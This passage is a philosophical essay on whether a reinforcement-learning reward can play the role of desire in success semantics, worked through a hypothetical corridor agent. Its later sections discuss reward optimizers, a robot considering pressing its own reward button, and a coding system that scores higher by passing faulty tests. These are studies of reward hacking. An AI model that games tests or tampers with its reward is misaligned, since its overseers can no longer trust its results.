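# Whether a training reward can play the role of desire in fixing belief content

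## Why a theory of belief needs desires, and what a reward is

Success semantics is a family of theories in the philosophy of mind about what gives a belief its content, meaning what the belief is about and what would make it true. On these theories, a belief's content is the condition under which actions based on it succeed. An action succeeds when it fulfils the desire behind it, so the theories cannot determine what an agent believes until something else has settled what the agent wants. This problem is old in the case of people and animals, but it has a newer form in AI systems trained by reinforcement learning. In this method, one program gives the system's behaviour a score, called the reward, and another adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The reward resembles a desire, but it is an open question whether it can serve as one. If it can, philosophers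 could use it to work out what such a system believes.

### The chicken and the caterpillars

The idea goes back to the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, in his half of Ramsey and Moore's *Facts and Propositions* (1927). A chicken has had unpleasant experiences with a certain sort of caterpillar and now avoids such caterpillars. Ramsey observed that we can say the chicken believes they are poisonous and mean only that it avoids them. He suggested that this is a belief about poison, rather than colour or hairiness, because avoiding the caterpillars is useful if and only if they are poisonous. In general, if some actions are useful exactly when p is the case, we might call those actions a belief that p, and the belief is true when p holds.

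Ramsey offered this tentatively. He thought an exact analysis would be very difficult, and he turned immediately to the beliefs that interested him more, the ones people express in words.

On Ramsey's formula, the content of a belief depends on what counts as useful to the believer, and so on what the believer wants. If a chicken wants to eat only wholesome things, leaving caterpillars alone is useful exactly when they are poisonous, so this behaviour is a belief that they are poisonous. If the chicken wants to eat only poisonous things, leaving the same caterpillars alone is useful exactly when they are harmless, so the same behaviour is a belief that they are harmless.

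### Whyte's principle

In 1990 J. T. Whyte replaced usefulness in Ramsey's proposal with the fulfilment of desires, and extended the proposal from chickens to believers in general. According to his principle, a belief's truth condition is the condition that guarantees that any desire will be fulfilled by the action that the desire and the belief would together cause. Nanay (2012) quotes this principle and then criticises it in *Success semantics*.

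The words "would cause" matter in Whyte's principle because many beliefs never lead to action, and some false ones lead to success by luck. González de Prado Salas (2018), in *Still Unsuccessful*, describes a traveller who thinks the four o'clock train leaves at five but catches it because his watch runs an hour fast. Whyte's principle covers all the actions a belief would produce, including those that never happen, and in many of these the traveller's mistake would make him miss the train.

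Critics most often attack the "guarantees" clause, partly because beliefs guide action in combination. In an example from Shojaeenejad's *Success Semantics* (2017), the belief that the nearby store is a bakery gets someone bread only together with beliefs about the opening hours, the price and the money in hand. Whyte therefore applied the principle to the whole set of beliefs at once. The content of a single belief is then whatever is common to the success conditions of every set it could belong to. Someone who has the bakery belief, wants a bread recipe and believes a friend works at the store will make a phone call. Buying bread and making the call have different success conditions, but both require the store to be a bakery. Nanay describes this method as solving simultaneous equations.

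Ignorance is a harder problem. A walker correctly believes that she poured water into her flask, but she goes thirsty because the flask has a hole she never thought about. Whyte's answer was that anyone who acts also believes that nothing stands in the way, so the failure is due to a false belief after all. Nanay replies that an agent need only lack the belief that something stands in the way. And if we define the extra belief as whatever would make success certain, the principle becomes true by definition and explains nothing. Shojaeenejad would weaken "guarantees" to "makes more likely", and González de Prado Salas argues that the later repairs fail too. The objection is serious, and nobody has clearly answered it. But it would arise whatever the agent desired, so it doesn't help us decide what should count as a desire.

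The remaining clause is "any desire", and everything below depends on it. Dokic and Engel point out in *Ramsey's Principle Re-Situated* (2004) that the results of acting on a belief vary with the goal, while the truth condition stays fixed. Suppose the walker's flask is sound and she believes there is water in it, so she drinks from it when she is thirsty. If thirst were her only desire, she would succeed as long as the flask held something thirst-quenching, such as lemonade. But the same belief would also lead her to use the flask to rinse a cut. Lemonade is no good for that, and salt water would rinse the cut but not quench her thirst. Each further desire rules out some rival contents, and "water" is among the few that remain.

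Because of this clause, applying the principle to a belief requires the satisfaction conditions of every desire with which the belief could combine, as Chandler (2006) notes in *Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions*. A desire's satisfaction condition is the state of affairs that would fulfil it, and the principle takes all of these conditions as given.

### The circle

The natural account of a desire's satisfaction conditions mirrors the account of belief. A desire is for whatever the actions it causes would bring about if the beliefs behind them were true, a principle Whyte also stated. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes a passage in which the philosopher Robert Stalnaker defines desire and belief in terms of each other: to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and to believe something is to be disposed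 to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true.

Two readings of why the chicken leaves the caterpillars alone satisfy both definitions. On the ordinary reading, it wants to eat only wholesome things and believes the caterpillars are poisonous. On the perverse reading, it wants to eat only poisonous things and believes the caterpillars are harmless. The perverse reading satisfies the definitions because leaving the caterpillars alone fulfils the desire if they are harmless, and the desire tends to produce what it is for when the belief is true. Watching the chicken eat grain doesn't help, because a defender of the perverse reading can add that it believes the grain is poisonous, and the two definitions alone allow such additions indefinitely.

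Some philosophers accept the circle. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report that many of those who define mental states by dispositions think belief and desire come only together, so one has to ask whether an agent's dispositions as a whole are those of something that acts on its beliefs to satisfy its desires. Dokic and Engel, in an earlier book, called the circle harmless as long as one has independent evidence for attributing either the beliefs or the desires. Shojaeenejad replies that this turns a theory of what content is into a rule of thumb for detecting it. One can also use a standard logical device to define both at once, by stating that there are two kinds of state that interact in a specified way and calling one kind beliefs and the other desires. But Shojaeenejad argues that the two principles describe the interaction in too little detail even to show which kind is which.

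Anyone who hopes to explain content in terms of causes and effects does seem to need some desires whose satisfaction conditions do not depend on beliefs. Dokic and Engel deny that an independent account of such desires is possible, and they do not claim that their own version of success semantics reduces content to something else. Whyte did want a reduction, so he started from a few basic desires and identified what each is a desire for as whatever makes it go away and reinforces the behaviour that brought this about. Training rewards also reinforce an AI system's behaviour.

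### What a reward is

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a score. The part of the system that turns inputs into actions is called the policy. After the policy acts and its surroundings change, a reward function, which is a rule or program that somebody has chosen, assigns a numerical score to what happened. An update rule then changes the policy's internal settings so that actions that led to higher scores become more likely in similar situations. This process repeats, often millions of times. Nobody shows the system the correct action, so it has to find good ones by trying them.

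Haas's *Reinforcement learning* uses coffee to illustrate the difference between reward and value. Drinking the coffee may be rewarding in itself. Grinding the beans has high value because it leads to the coffee, even though the grinding itself is not rewarding. A value function estimates how much reward to expect from a given situation onward, and many training methods learn one to judge actions whose reward comes late.

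Researchers commonly describe reinforcement learning in terms of what the agent wants, and they usually say its objective is to collect as much reward as it can over time. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists as one of its dogmas the reward hypothesis, the claim that we can think of all goals and purposes as the maximisation of a reward signal. Anyone who accepts this hypothesis will find it natural to treat the reward as the agent's desire without further argument.

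But "agent" in this sense usually covers two separate things, the policy and the machinery that trains it. Typically, the reward goes to the update rule, and the policy never receives it as an input. When training ends, engineers normally deploy the policy alone, without the reward function, the update rule, or any value function that served only to guide the training.

Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of 7 means nothing on its own. One can stretch or shift a scale of utilities without changing any preferences, so the numbers matter only through the preferences they represent. Abel and Ho treat reward as a notation whose meaning lies in a ranking of policies from better to worse. Haas points out that in machine learning, researchers design the reward to communicate what they want the system to achieve. If so, the reward gets its meaning from the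 researchers' desires rather than the system's.

A reward function that scores each step without regard to earlier ones also cannot express everything a designer might clearly want. Abel and Ho restate a 2021 theorem that, for some ways of sorting policies into good and bad, no such function makes every good policy earn more than every bad one. For example, suppose a system passes through two junctions, the second being the same whichever way it turned at the first, and its designers want it to turn the same way at both but don't care which way. Left-left and right-right must then each earn more than left-right and right-left. But the two good policies together contain one left turn and one right turn at each junction, and so do the two bad ones. The two pairs therefore earn the same total, so the good policies cannot both earn more than the bad ones.

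Developers pretrain large language models, the systems behind chatbots, on enormous quantities of text before training them with reward. In pretraining, they adjust the network to predict what comes next. This process has a training signal, but it comes from comparing each prediction with the actual text, not from scoring the consequences of an action. Reward comes afterwards, from human or AI judgements of the model's answers or from automatic checks, such as whether a piece of code runs. Haas mentions a similar order in a system for the board game Go, which learned from human games before it improved by playing against itself. In both cases, the network already has many internal states that respond to features of its inputs when reward training begins. A theorist who wants reward to fix the content of those states has to explain how it can do so when it did not create them.

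### The corridor agent

A small example helps show what depends on the choice of desire. The corridor agent walks down a corridor that ends in two doors, one green and one red. The green door is sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. Throughout training, a coin lay behind the green door, and the reward function gave 1 when the agent fetched the coin and 0 otherwise. The trained policy has an inner state, M, which is active when the green door is on the left and makes the agent go left. When M is inactive, the agent goes right.

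According to Whyte's principle, the content of M is the condition that guarantees that going left will fulfil the desire M works with. If the agent wants the coin, M means that the coin is on the left. If it wants to reach the green door, M means that the green door is on the left. If it wants reward, M means that there is reward on the left. In training, these conditions were all true together or all false together, so we can't tell from the agent's training record which one M means.

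Two changes to the corridor separate them. In the first, somebody moves the coin behind the red door, and the reward function still gives reward for the coin. In the second, the coin stays behind the green door, but a fault in the scoring program makes it give reward for opening the red door. The green door stays on the left in both.

| What the agent wants | Content of M | Coin moved behind the red door | Scoring fault pays for the red door |
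|---|---|---|---|
| The coin | Coin on the left | False | True |
| The green door | Green door on the left | True | True |
| Reward | Reward on the left | False | False |

M is active in both altered corridors, and the agent goes left in both. When the coin has moved, an observer who thinks the agent desires the coin will say that it has a false belief and fails, while an observer who thinks it desires the green door will say that it has a true belief and gets what it wants.

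The "any desire" clause helped narrow down the content in the flask case because the walker had several uses for water. It can't do that for the corridor agent, which has only one desire, so whatever we put in the place of that desire settles the content of M by itself. One could take this as a reason to deny that M is a belief. Shojaeenejad counts it in favour of success semantics that it withholds determinate content from rocks, tree rings and bacteria, which lack the flexible combinations of belief and desire that people have. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that on a theory like Stalnaker's, even a simple reinforcement learning agent could have beliefs, provided it responds to changes in its surroundings in ways that promote its goals. That takes the goals as given, but the corridor agent's goals are what is in dispute. Still, Ramsey's chicken, as he described it, was hardly more complex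 inside, and M is simple enough for us to see exactly how each choice of desire affects its content.

Several things could play the role of desire. The most direct candidate is the reward itself, which could mean either a desire to receive reward or a desire for the thing the reward was given for, here the coin. Another is what the system has learned about value, in a value function, in a critic (a network that learns a value function during training to help adjust the policy) or in a reward model (a network that learns to predict which outputs people or other AI systems favour, and then supplies the reward). A third is a learned goal, an outcome the trained policy brings about across changed circumstances whether or not anyone rewarded it. The agent that keeps heading for the green door after the coin has moved may have such a goal. A fourth candidate lies outside the system, in the intentions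 of the designers, who presumably wanted coins. The last is a goal written in a prompt. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss language agents, which are language models running in a loop with a memory and goals recorded as text. One such agent, in a simulated town, had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party written into its description, and it invited every resident. The corridor agent cannot read, but one could build a version that can and put an instruction at the entrance.

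## What reinforces behaviour as what is desired

Whyte based his account of basic desires on Bertrand Russell's idea that getting what we want makes the wanting stop. On Russell's view, a desire is for whatever would end its influence on what we do. But many things end a desire without fulfilling it. A glass of sour milk will put a hungry person off food, as Chandler notes, and so will a hard punch in the stomach.

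But nobody who loses their appetite in this way looks for sour milk the next time they are hungry. So in *The Normal Rewards of Success* (1991) Whyte added the condition that the outcome must also strengthen the behaviour that led to it. Together the two conditions make up reinforcing satisfaction. Chandler describes a chain in which a desire D causes an action A, A causes an outcome G, and G ends D. D is a desire for G if the ending of D also makes D more likely to cause A in future. For example, someone who wants chocolate goes to the fridge and eats some, the wanting stops, and the next craving is more likely to send her to the fridge. This description doesn't mention her beliefs, as Whyte intended.

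He meant the condition to cover what would happen as well as what has happened, so on his account a person can want chocolate without ever having eaten any. Fred Dretske's earlier account did not allow this, because it relied on an agent's actual learning.

Some desires don't work like this. A person's wish to be cremated can't reinforce anything she does, since it is fulfilled only after her death. Whyte's plan was to start with the basic desires, use them to fix the content of the beliefs they work with, use those beliefs to fix the content of further desires, and so on. Chandler thinks the plan fails at the first step. If a belief works only with the basic desire we started from, we can't use it to fix the content of any other desire. If it also works with other desires, we can't fix its content from the basic desire alone, because the "any desire" clause brings in all of them. This is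 a serious problem for a theory of human minds, but not for the corridor agent, which has at most one desire.

### Cherries, real and imitation

Whyte saw two problems for his own account. Suppose a woman wants to have some cherries, and a friend slips a bag of them into her handbag without her noticing. Her desire has come true without reinforcing satisfaction, since she keeps searching for cherries and becomes no more likely to repeat anything she did. Or suppose she wants to eat real cherries because she thinks they are healthier, and a trader sells her imitation ones that taste the same. Her craving stops and she goes back to the same trader next time, although she never got what she wanted. In Shojaeenejad's version of the second case, a fraudulent investment service shows its victim a rising balance on a screen. The victim is losing money, but seeing the balance rise quiets the desire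 for more money, at least for a while, and encourages another payment.

Whyte argued that a basic desire is for what would reinforcingly satisfy it under normal conditions. He defined those conditions in terms of perception, so that the object of a desire is whatever would go on satisfying it however much the agent's senses improved. With a better palate, the woman would notice the imitation cherries, and they would no longer satisfy her. He couldn't define normal conditions as those in which reinforcement and fulfilment coincide, because that would assume what he was trying to explain, or as the usual conditions, because people might usually be wrong.

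Anandi Hattiangadi objected in 2007 that we can't decide what counts as an improvement in someone's senses without assuming something about what she wants. Defining an improvement as an ability to tell more things apart would avoid that assumption, but we would then have to consider what she would like if she could distinguish subatomic particles, which has no bearing on her taste for cherries. We want to consider only her ability to tell cherries from imitations, and we pick out that ability because we already know that she wants cherries. Sharper senses might also change the desire. Someone who now enjoys any cherry might, with a finer palate, want only those of a certain acidity. I think Hattiangadi's objection succeeds, although the circularity is a little less obvious than it first appears.

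Shojaeenejad repairs the account by dropping normal conditions and starting from simpler desires. These are sensory inclinations (Shojaeenejad calls them immediate desires), which are urges towards some inner state of one's own, such as a taste or relief from an itch. An imitation cherry fully satisfies an inclination towards a cherry-like taste. The taste reinforces behaviour whether or not the person has any belief about it, as it presumably does in infants, so a mistake cannot make what reinforces differ from what is wanted. If the taste came from random stimulation of the brain, there would be no behaviour to strengthen, but Shojaeenejad says the taste would still tend to reinforce. Had pressing a button caused it, the person would be more likely to press the button again.

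The rest of the mind is then built in levels. The first beliefs, or perhaps perceptions, take their content from sensory inclinations. One might be that this round red thing will taste of cherry if I bite it, which is false if the thing is a painted stone. These states fix the content of a second level of desires, which fix the content of a second level of beliefs. This avoids Chandler's dilemma only because the first beliefs take their content from the inclinations alone, whatever other desires they later combine with, and that relaxes the "any desire" clause. It also means that the first-level states represent very little about the world. If someone kept the woman's brain in a vat and a computer supplied the same tastes in response to the same attempts to move, her first-level states would be true or false of the computer's program. To care whether a cherry is genuine, she needs higher-level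 states and some grasp of what causes her experiences.

Under the repair, what an agent desires is the same thing that reinforces its behaviour, and that thing is inside the agent. Reward in machine learning might seem ideal for this purpose, since all it does is reinforce behaviour.

### Radioman and the reward theory

A second argument reaches a similar conclusion without the circularity in Whyte's account. Warren Quinn argued against dispositional accounts of desire like Stalnaker's by describing a man, now known as Radioman, who turns on every radio he comes across. He gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. Pober (2024) uses the case in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* to introduce a theory that Timothy Schroeder and Nomy Arpaly developed. Radioman doesn't seem to want the radios on, so desire must require more than a disposition to act. If that is right, the corridor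 agent's habit of heading for the green door doesn't show that it wants anything either.

For Arpaly and Schroeder, in *In Praise of Desire* (2014), the missing ingredient is reward. To desire P for its own sake is to constitute P as a reward. "Reward" has a technical sense here. It means something that triggers a particular kind of learning, in which a system compares what it received with what it expected and strengthens or weakens behaviour accordingly. To constitute P as a reward is to be so organised that representing P as the case contributes to this learning signal. Their example is a novice dancer, Juan, who steps back as his partner steps forward and sees her smile. If his brain responds with a positive learning signal, then he wanted the smile, or something it signified, such as her approval. The desire is the standing organisation and not the momentary signal, so Juan can have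 it while he is asleep. (Pober moves desire from the reward received to the reward expected.)

In people and many other animals, this organisation is the midbrain dopamine system. Schroeder argues that this one system underlies the various things we associate with wanting, including action and pleasure, and that its essential function is to cause learning. In *Can machines have desires?*, Tan collects evidence for this. Rats that heard a tone and then received stimulation of the dopamine system became better at processing that tone, but not when experimenters blocked the dopamine receptors. In another study, heroin addicts pressed a lever three thousand times in 45 minutes for a dose of morphine that they rated as worthless, though they wouldn't do it for salt water. The morphine seems to have rewarded them without giving them pleasure.

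The theory's defenders admit that it is counterintuitive. Among the theories of desire that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) surveys, those based on learning are the least plausible before one considers the science. They allow that a creature that can neither move nor feel could have a desire, provided it can represent things and learn from them in the right way. A reviewer of Schroeder's earlier book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews also found a gap in the argument. In ordinary speech, a reward is something one wants and has earned or worked for, while in psychology it is whatever reinforces behaviour. Schroeder treats the two senses as one when he argues that learning theory reveals the nature of reward, that reward is getting what one desires, and that learning theory therefore reveals the nature of desire. This step is at least arguable for people, since what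 reinforces our behaviour is so often what we wanted, but it begs the question for machines, because "reward" has only ever had the technical sense there.

Pober mentions in passing a harder version of Quinn's case, in which Radioman's reward system does produce the right signal when he turns on a radio, and at no other time. Does he now want the radios on? The corridor agent in training is very like this man, with one source of reinforcement and no feelings about it. Anyone who thinks the second Radioman still wants nothing should presumably say the same about the agent. Arpaly and Schroeder can answer that intuitions about odd cases don't decide the matter, because desire is a natural kind, and its nature is whatever science finds behind our actions, feelings and thoughts when we want things. But whether the agent has desires then depends on how broadly we define the kind. Some machines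 belong to it if learning from the difference between received and expected reward is enough. If the system must also stir feelings and direct attention, the corridor agent almost certainly doesn't qualify.

### Tan's argument about machines

Tan draws the kind broadly and argues that some existing programs have desires. The example is a standard exercise called CartPole, in which a program keeps a hinged pole upright by pushing a cart one way or the other. The program has two parts. An actor chooses the push, and a critic estimates how much reward each push will bring. After the push, the program compares the actual reward r with the critic's estimate V:

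δ = r − V

If the critic predicted 0.4 and the reward is 1, δ is 0.6. The critic raises its estimate for that push in that situation, and the actor becomes more likely to choose it. If the critic predicted 1 and the reward is 0.4, δ is −0.6 and the push becomes less likely.

The reward theory requires that the system represent something as a reward, so Tan must first show that the system represents anything at all. Tan uses Nicholas Shea's theory of content. Roughly, a system's inner states have content if the system reliably brings about some outcome in varying circumstances, a process such as learning explains why it does so, and it exploits correlations between those states and the world. A trained program rights the pole whichever way it tips. It learned to do this from feedback, and the learning worked because δ tracked the gap between actual and estimated reward. Tan then argues that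 the program treats r as a reward because of r's position in the subtraction. If the program calculated V − r instead, it would come to favour pushes that brought less reward than expected. If the reward theory is true, the program therefore has a desire.

Tan does establish that a program of this sort contains something that works like the learning signal in a brain. Schroeder's condition requires only that the reward contribute to this signal, and it still does when learning is complete. A corridor agent with a perfect critic expects 1, receives 1, and gets a δ of 0, so the coin no longer strengthens anything, but without the coin δ would have been −1.

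It is less clear what the program is supposed to desire. The reward theory is about desires that P, for some particular P. Tan treats an upright pole as the outcome that matters when arguing that the program's states have content, but treats r as the reward when arguing that the program constitutes something as a reward. Desiring an upright pole is different from desiring a high value of r, and the two desires give different contents to any belief that works with them.

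### The corridor agent in training

If the update rule is still running, the corridor agent is still learning and by design meets Whyte's second condition, that the outcome strengthens the behaviour that led to it. The first condition is harder to meet. It requires an inner state that drives the agent down the corridor and that the outcome switches off.

The only inner state we know of is M. It may well switch off when the agent passes through the green door and can no longer see it, but it would also switch off if someone hung a curtain over the door. In any case, M is supposed to be the belief. The agent's tendency to walk to a door and go through it is in the policy's settings, and it doesn't switch off when the agent gets the coin. The agent stops because the trial ends, and failed trials end the same way. A full chicken stops pecking even with grain in front of it, but nothing in the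 corridor agent corresponds to being full.

An agent could do better than the plain corridor agent if it had a battery and a coin-operated charger, and its policy could read the battery level. With a reward for each recharge and a small penalty for every step, it should learn to fetch coins when the battery is low and to stay where it is when the battery is full. A low reading would then drive the fetching, and a recharge would both end the low reading and earn the reward that strengthens the fetching. The low-battery state is plausibly one of Whyte's basic desires. So his account doesn't rule out machines, but it does rule out the plain corridor agent, and presumably any trained system whose motivation is the same before and after it succeeds.

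Someone who wants to keep reward in the role of desire should therefore rely on Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, which has no switching-off condition. It does require a representation that belongs to the agent and feeds the learning signal.

### Whose reward it is

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) sets out axioms under which pursuing a goal amounts to maximising reward. It counts both the agent's own desires and those of its designer as goals. Because the same formalism applies to both, we can't use it to determine whether a given reward function expresses the agent's desires or the designer's.

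When an owner trains a dog to sit for biscuits, the owner decides that sitting earns a biscuit, but the dog is the reason biscuits reinforce its behaviour. The corridor agent's designers determine both what earns a reward and what makes it reinforcing, because they write the reward function and the update rule, which treats 1 as better than 0. If the agent is just the policy, which is what training changes, then nothing in the agent makes anything a reward.

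The best reply is that the agent includes more than the policy. Tan attributes the desire to the actor and critic together, and one could also include the update rule. A person's dopamine system trains the rest of her brain, and we count both as parts of her. Engineers separate the policy from its training machinery for convenience, but philosophers needn't do the same. Counting that machinery as part of the agent seems reasonable to me for a system that keeps learning throughout its life.

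The view that an agent desires whatever reinforces its behaviour has odd consequences, however. Suppose an engineer edits the reward function overnight so that the red door is rewarded instead of the green one. In the morning the policy is unchanged, and the agent still heads for the green door. If the agent wants reward, it now has a false belief about where reward is, although nothing has changed in the part of it that chooses doors. A defender can reply that habits work this way. Tan describes a man, Phong, who leaves the refrigerator door open whenever he is hungry and in a hurry, though he has never wanted it open and is annoyed when the milk goes off. Behaviour can continue without a desire behind it, and the defender can say that this is true of the agent's first few trips to the green door that morning.

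I think this defence concedes too much. If going left is a habit, then M and the desire for reward do not combine to cause it. M causes it alone, and the reward strengthens or weakens the connection afterwards. But Whyte's principle concerns actions that a belief and a desire cause together. In people, as Tan points out, the reward system also feeds into the part of the brain that selects actions, and patients who lose enough of that system to Parkinson's disease become paralysed. In Tan's version of CartPole, the critic's estimates likewise feed into the actor's choice. Nothing comparable feeds into the corridor agent's choice. The reward theory could therefore be right about what a desire is, and the agent could have one, without that desire combining with M to cause the action.

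### The number, the weight or the coin

Even if we set that doubt aside and assume that the agent desires its reward and acts on the desire, we still have to say what it desires. Suppose the agent brings back a coin, and the scoring program recognises coins by weighing them. The candidates are the coin itself, which is an outcome in the world; the fact that an object of a certain weight has landed on the scale, which is what the program measures; and the number 1 that goes to the update rule.

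The agent gets a reward of 1 for a steel washer of the right weight, just as an imitation cherry ends a craving in Whyte's example. If the scale jams, the agent gets nothing for a real coin, like Whyte's woman with cherries in her handbag. We can find out whether the number, the weight or the coin reinforces behaviour by supplying each without the others. The number strengthens the agent's behaviour even when there is nothing on the scale. The weight does so only if the program turns it into a number, and the coin only if the scale registers it. By this test the agent desires the number, as we would expect from the repair based on sensory inclinations. The number is the nearest thing in a machine to a taste, as long as we count the update rule as part of the agent.

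There is some reason to think that the agent desires the weight rather than the scale's signal. If we put the scoring program inside the agent too, the scale becomes one of its senses, and we don't usually think that people desire the signals their senses send. Schroeder similarly holds that a hungry person wants, for its own sake, blood sugar and similar quantities to be at the levels that the brain monitors and regulates. The *Notre Dame* reviewer thought it a stretch to say that a hungry child reaching for a roll wants the roll only as a means to this. The complaint is fair for a child, who has many other states that are about rolls, but the corridor agent has no other states to set against the scale.

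The claim that the agent desires the coin is harder to defend. We might say that the agent desires whatever would earn reward if the measurements were better, as Whyte did with the senses. We would have to improve the scale, because improving the policy's own camera would not change what earns reward. And we would have to make the scale better at telling coins from washers, rather than, say, old coins from new ones. We know to choose that improvement only because we know what the designers wanted, so Hattiangadi's objection applies again.

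Shea's theory, which Tan relies on, is more promising. Shea asks which correlation explains the success of an animal's behaviour without help from any other. A frog's eye responds to small dark moving things, but the wanted correlation is with nutritious flying objects, because catching small dark things is useful to the frog only if they feed it. By the same reasoning, the number would be about coins if coins explained why going through the green door succeeds. But nourishment kept the frog's ancestors alive, which is why frogs still snap at such things, and coins do nothing comparable for the corridor agent. Washers would have trained it equally well. Only the designers would notice the difference, and they might rewrite the reward function if their agent started to bring back washers. So coins are relevant only because of the designers' purposes, which are a separate candidate for the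 role of desire.

The arguments from reinforcement therefore best support the number as the object of desire. This is uncomfortable, because an agent that could set the number itself would have no use for coins. But people sometimes take drugs that act directly on their reward systems, and a theory of desire shouldn't assume that this can't happen.

Each choice gives M a different content. In two example corridors, the green door is on the left and M is active. In the first, a washer has replaced the coin behind the green door. The second has the scoring fault from the earlier example.

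| What the agent desires | Content of M | Washer behind the green door | Scoring fault pays for the red door |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number | Going left will earn a 1 | True | False |
| The measured weight | Something of a coin's weight is on the left | True | True |
| The coin | A coin is on the left | False | True |

If reinforcement settles what the agent desires, we should accept the first row. M then means that going left will earn a 1, and its content doesn't involve coins or green doors. This reading requires counting the update rule as part of the agent and finding some way for the desire to help cause the turn to the left. If the agent is the policy alone, reinforcement gives it no desire, so success semantics can't use the reward to assign M any content.

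## Reward as a cause of the policy or as evidence of value

Even if the agent is only the policy, reward still explains why the policy behaves as it does. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that reward only shapes the policy and doesn't thereby become what the policy aims at. Many textbooks assert with little argument that the policy does aim at reward, and Turner believed this while completing a doctorate in reinforcement learning theory.

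### Reward in the update rule

The relevant mathematics belongs to policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly from the rewards that follow its actions. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, set out a class of them under the name REINFORCE. *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the update in one line. With w for the policy's weights, which are its adjustable settings, it is:

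w ← w + α R ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in situation s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the change in the weights that would most increase that probability. R is the total reward that followed the action, and α is the learning rate, a small number that an engineer chooses.

Suppose that a single weight w connects M to going left in the corridor agent, and that when M is active the agent goes left with probability 1/(1 + e^−w). Training starts with w at 0, so at first the agent goes left half the time. On one trial the green door is on the left, M is active, and the agent happens to go left and fetch the coin, so R is 1. For this policy, the gradient term is one minus the probability of going left, or 0.5. If α is 0.4, the update is:

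w = 0 + 0.4 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.2

The next time M is active, the agent will go left with a probability of about 55%. If it had gone right, R would have been 0 and w would have stayed the same. A penalty of −1 for going left would have lowered w to −0.2 and the probability to 45%. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) uses the same returns, +1 and −1, to show that changing the return's sign reverses the update.

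The reward entered the algorithm only after the agent had acted, as a multiplier on the change to w. A reward of 2 would have had the same effect as doubling α, and nobody thinks the agent wants a higher learning rate. An engineer could build a policy that takes its past rewards as an input, but the algorithm works without this.

Williams showed that these updates follow the gradient of expected reward. That may be a reason to say that the training process as a whole aims at reward, but not that the agent it produces does. The corridor agent has M and a weight, and the average reward can rise without either of them representing reward. The process also doesn't always reach its supposed target. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes that the gradient is only a local direction, and following it doesn't guarantee the best policy.

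Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will end up with a reward-maximising policy. Turner objects that if they applied to us, we would all be drug addicts. If a drug on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, a learner that met the theorems' conditions would eventually go there to take it. The conditions typically require the learner to keep trying everything, which neither people nor practical AI systems do.

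### Turner's three claims

In a later review of the essay, Turner separated three claims in it. The most modest is that nothing in the definition of reinforcement learning makes reward the trained system's aim. The update formula is enough to establish this, so we can't infer that a system wants reward merely because it was trained on reward. But a theorist who thinks that a state's content depends on how learning produced it can accept the calculation above and still argue that reward gives the policy its aim.

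Turner also claims that reward functions in realistic settings don't represent goals, which contradicts the reward hypothesis. A good example is reward shaping, in which engineers add extra rewards to speed up learning. The corridor agent's designers might give it a reward of 0.1 for every step towards the doors, although they have no interest in steps. But this shows only that some reward functions don't express what their designers ultimately want. The designers of the plain corridor agent wanted coins, and they wrote a rule that rewarded collecting them. Turner's claim is much more plausible if it is about the trained policy, which need not share any goal that the designers wrote down.

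In his boldest claim, Turner predicts that reinforcement learning won't produce systems that primarily pursue their reward signal. He calls a system a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. A system could meet this definition without containing any representation of reward.

Turner's main argument for the prediction concerns what reward strengthens. Someone goes out for pizza with friends, and the taste triggers a reward signal in the brain. The signal strengthens the thoughts that led to the pizza, such as that the shop is nearby or that it will be fun to see friends. It strengthens thoughts about reward only if the person was having some. (Turner later corrected the suggestion that reward can only strengthen what is already there, since training also builds new patterns of thought.)

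In another example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Suppose the robot works out what the button does and considers pressing it. Pressing it would strengthen the robot's tendency to press the button, and it would then put less rubbish in bins. Since training has made the robot care about rubbish and not about the button, it has a reason to leave the button alone. The example assumes that the robot has already acquired a goal, so Turner's argument denies that reward plays the role of desire only by assigning that role to something the policy learned.

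Turner concedes that people care about reward to some extent. If they could have only the pizza or only the pleasure of eating it, most would probably take the pleasure, unless they were really hungry.

If a system thought about reward early in training, training would strengthen those thoughts. In 2022 Turner argued that a system starting from nothing has no more reason to think about reward early on than about the colour of the walls, because it doesn't know about reward, and that it will have other aims by the time it finds out. Turner withdrew this argument in 2025 because language models learn about reward in pretraining and can therefore think about it from the start of reinforcement learning. Turner now considers reward optimizers more likely than before, partly because models may have picked up the stereotype that clever AI systems pursue reward and may act it out. Turner still makes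 the testable prediction that ordinary training won't produce a reward optimizer spontaneously, and stands by the other two claims.

### Selection and planning

Training keeps whatever earns reward, but Turner argues that it doesn't follow that training favours a desire for reward, since evolution selected for reproductive fitness without producing animals that aim at it. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies it. In the corridor, reward always came with a coin and a green door, so training favoured a desire for any of the three equally.

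This reply is much weaker when one does not always accompany the other. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, consider a coding system that earns reward for passing tests, some of which are wrong. A system that wants only to write correct code will earn less than one that wants to pass every test. Wanting reward would lead to the highest-scoring behaviour, but so would wanting something that requires surviving training, or having a suitable combination of narrower motives.

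The corridor illustrates the patchwork. Suppose that on one trial in ten the scoring program rewards choosing the red door instead of the green one, and that a warning light comes on whenever it does. An agent that always fetches the coin averages 0.9. An agent that wants reward and understands the light averages 1, but so does an agent with a habit of heading for the green door unless the light is on. The update rule treats the last two agents the same, because it responds only to what they do.

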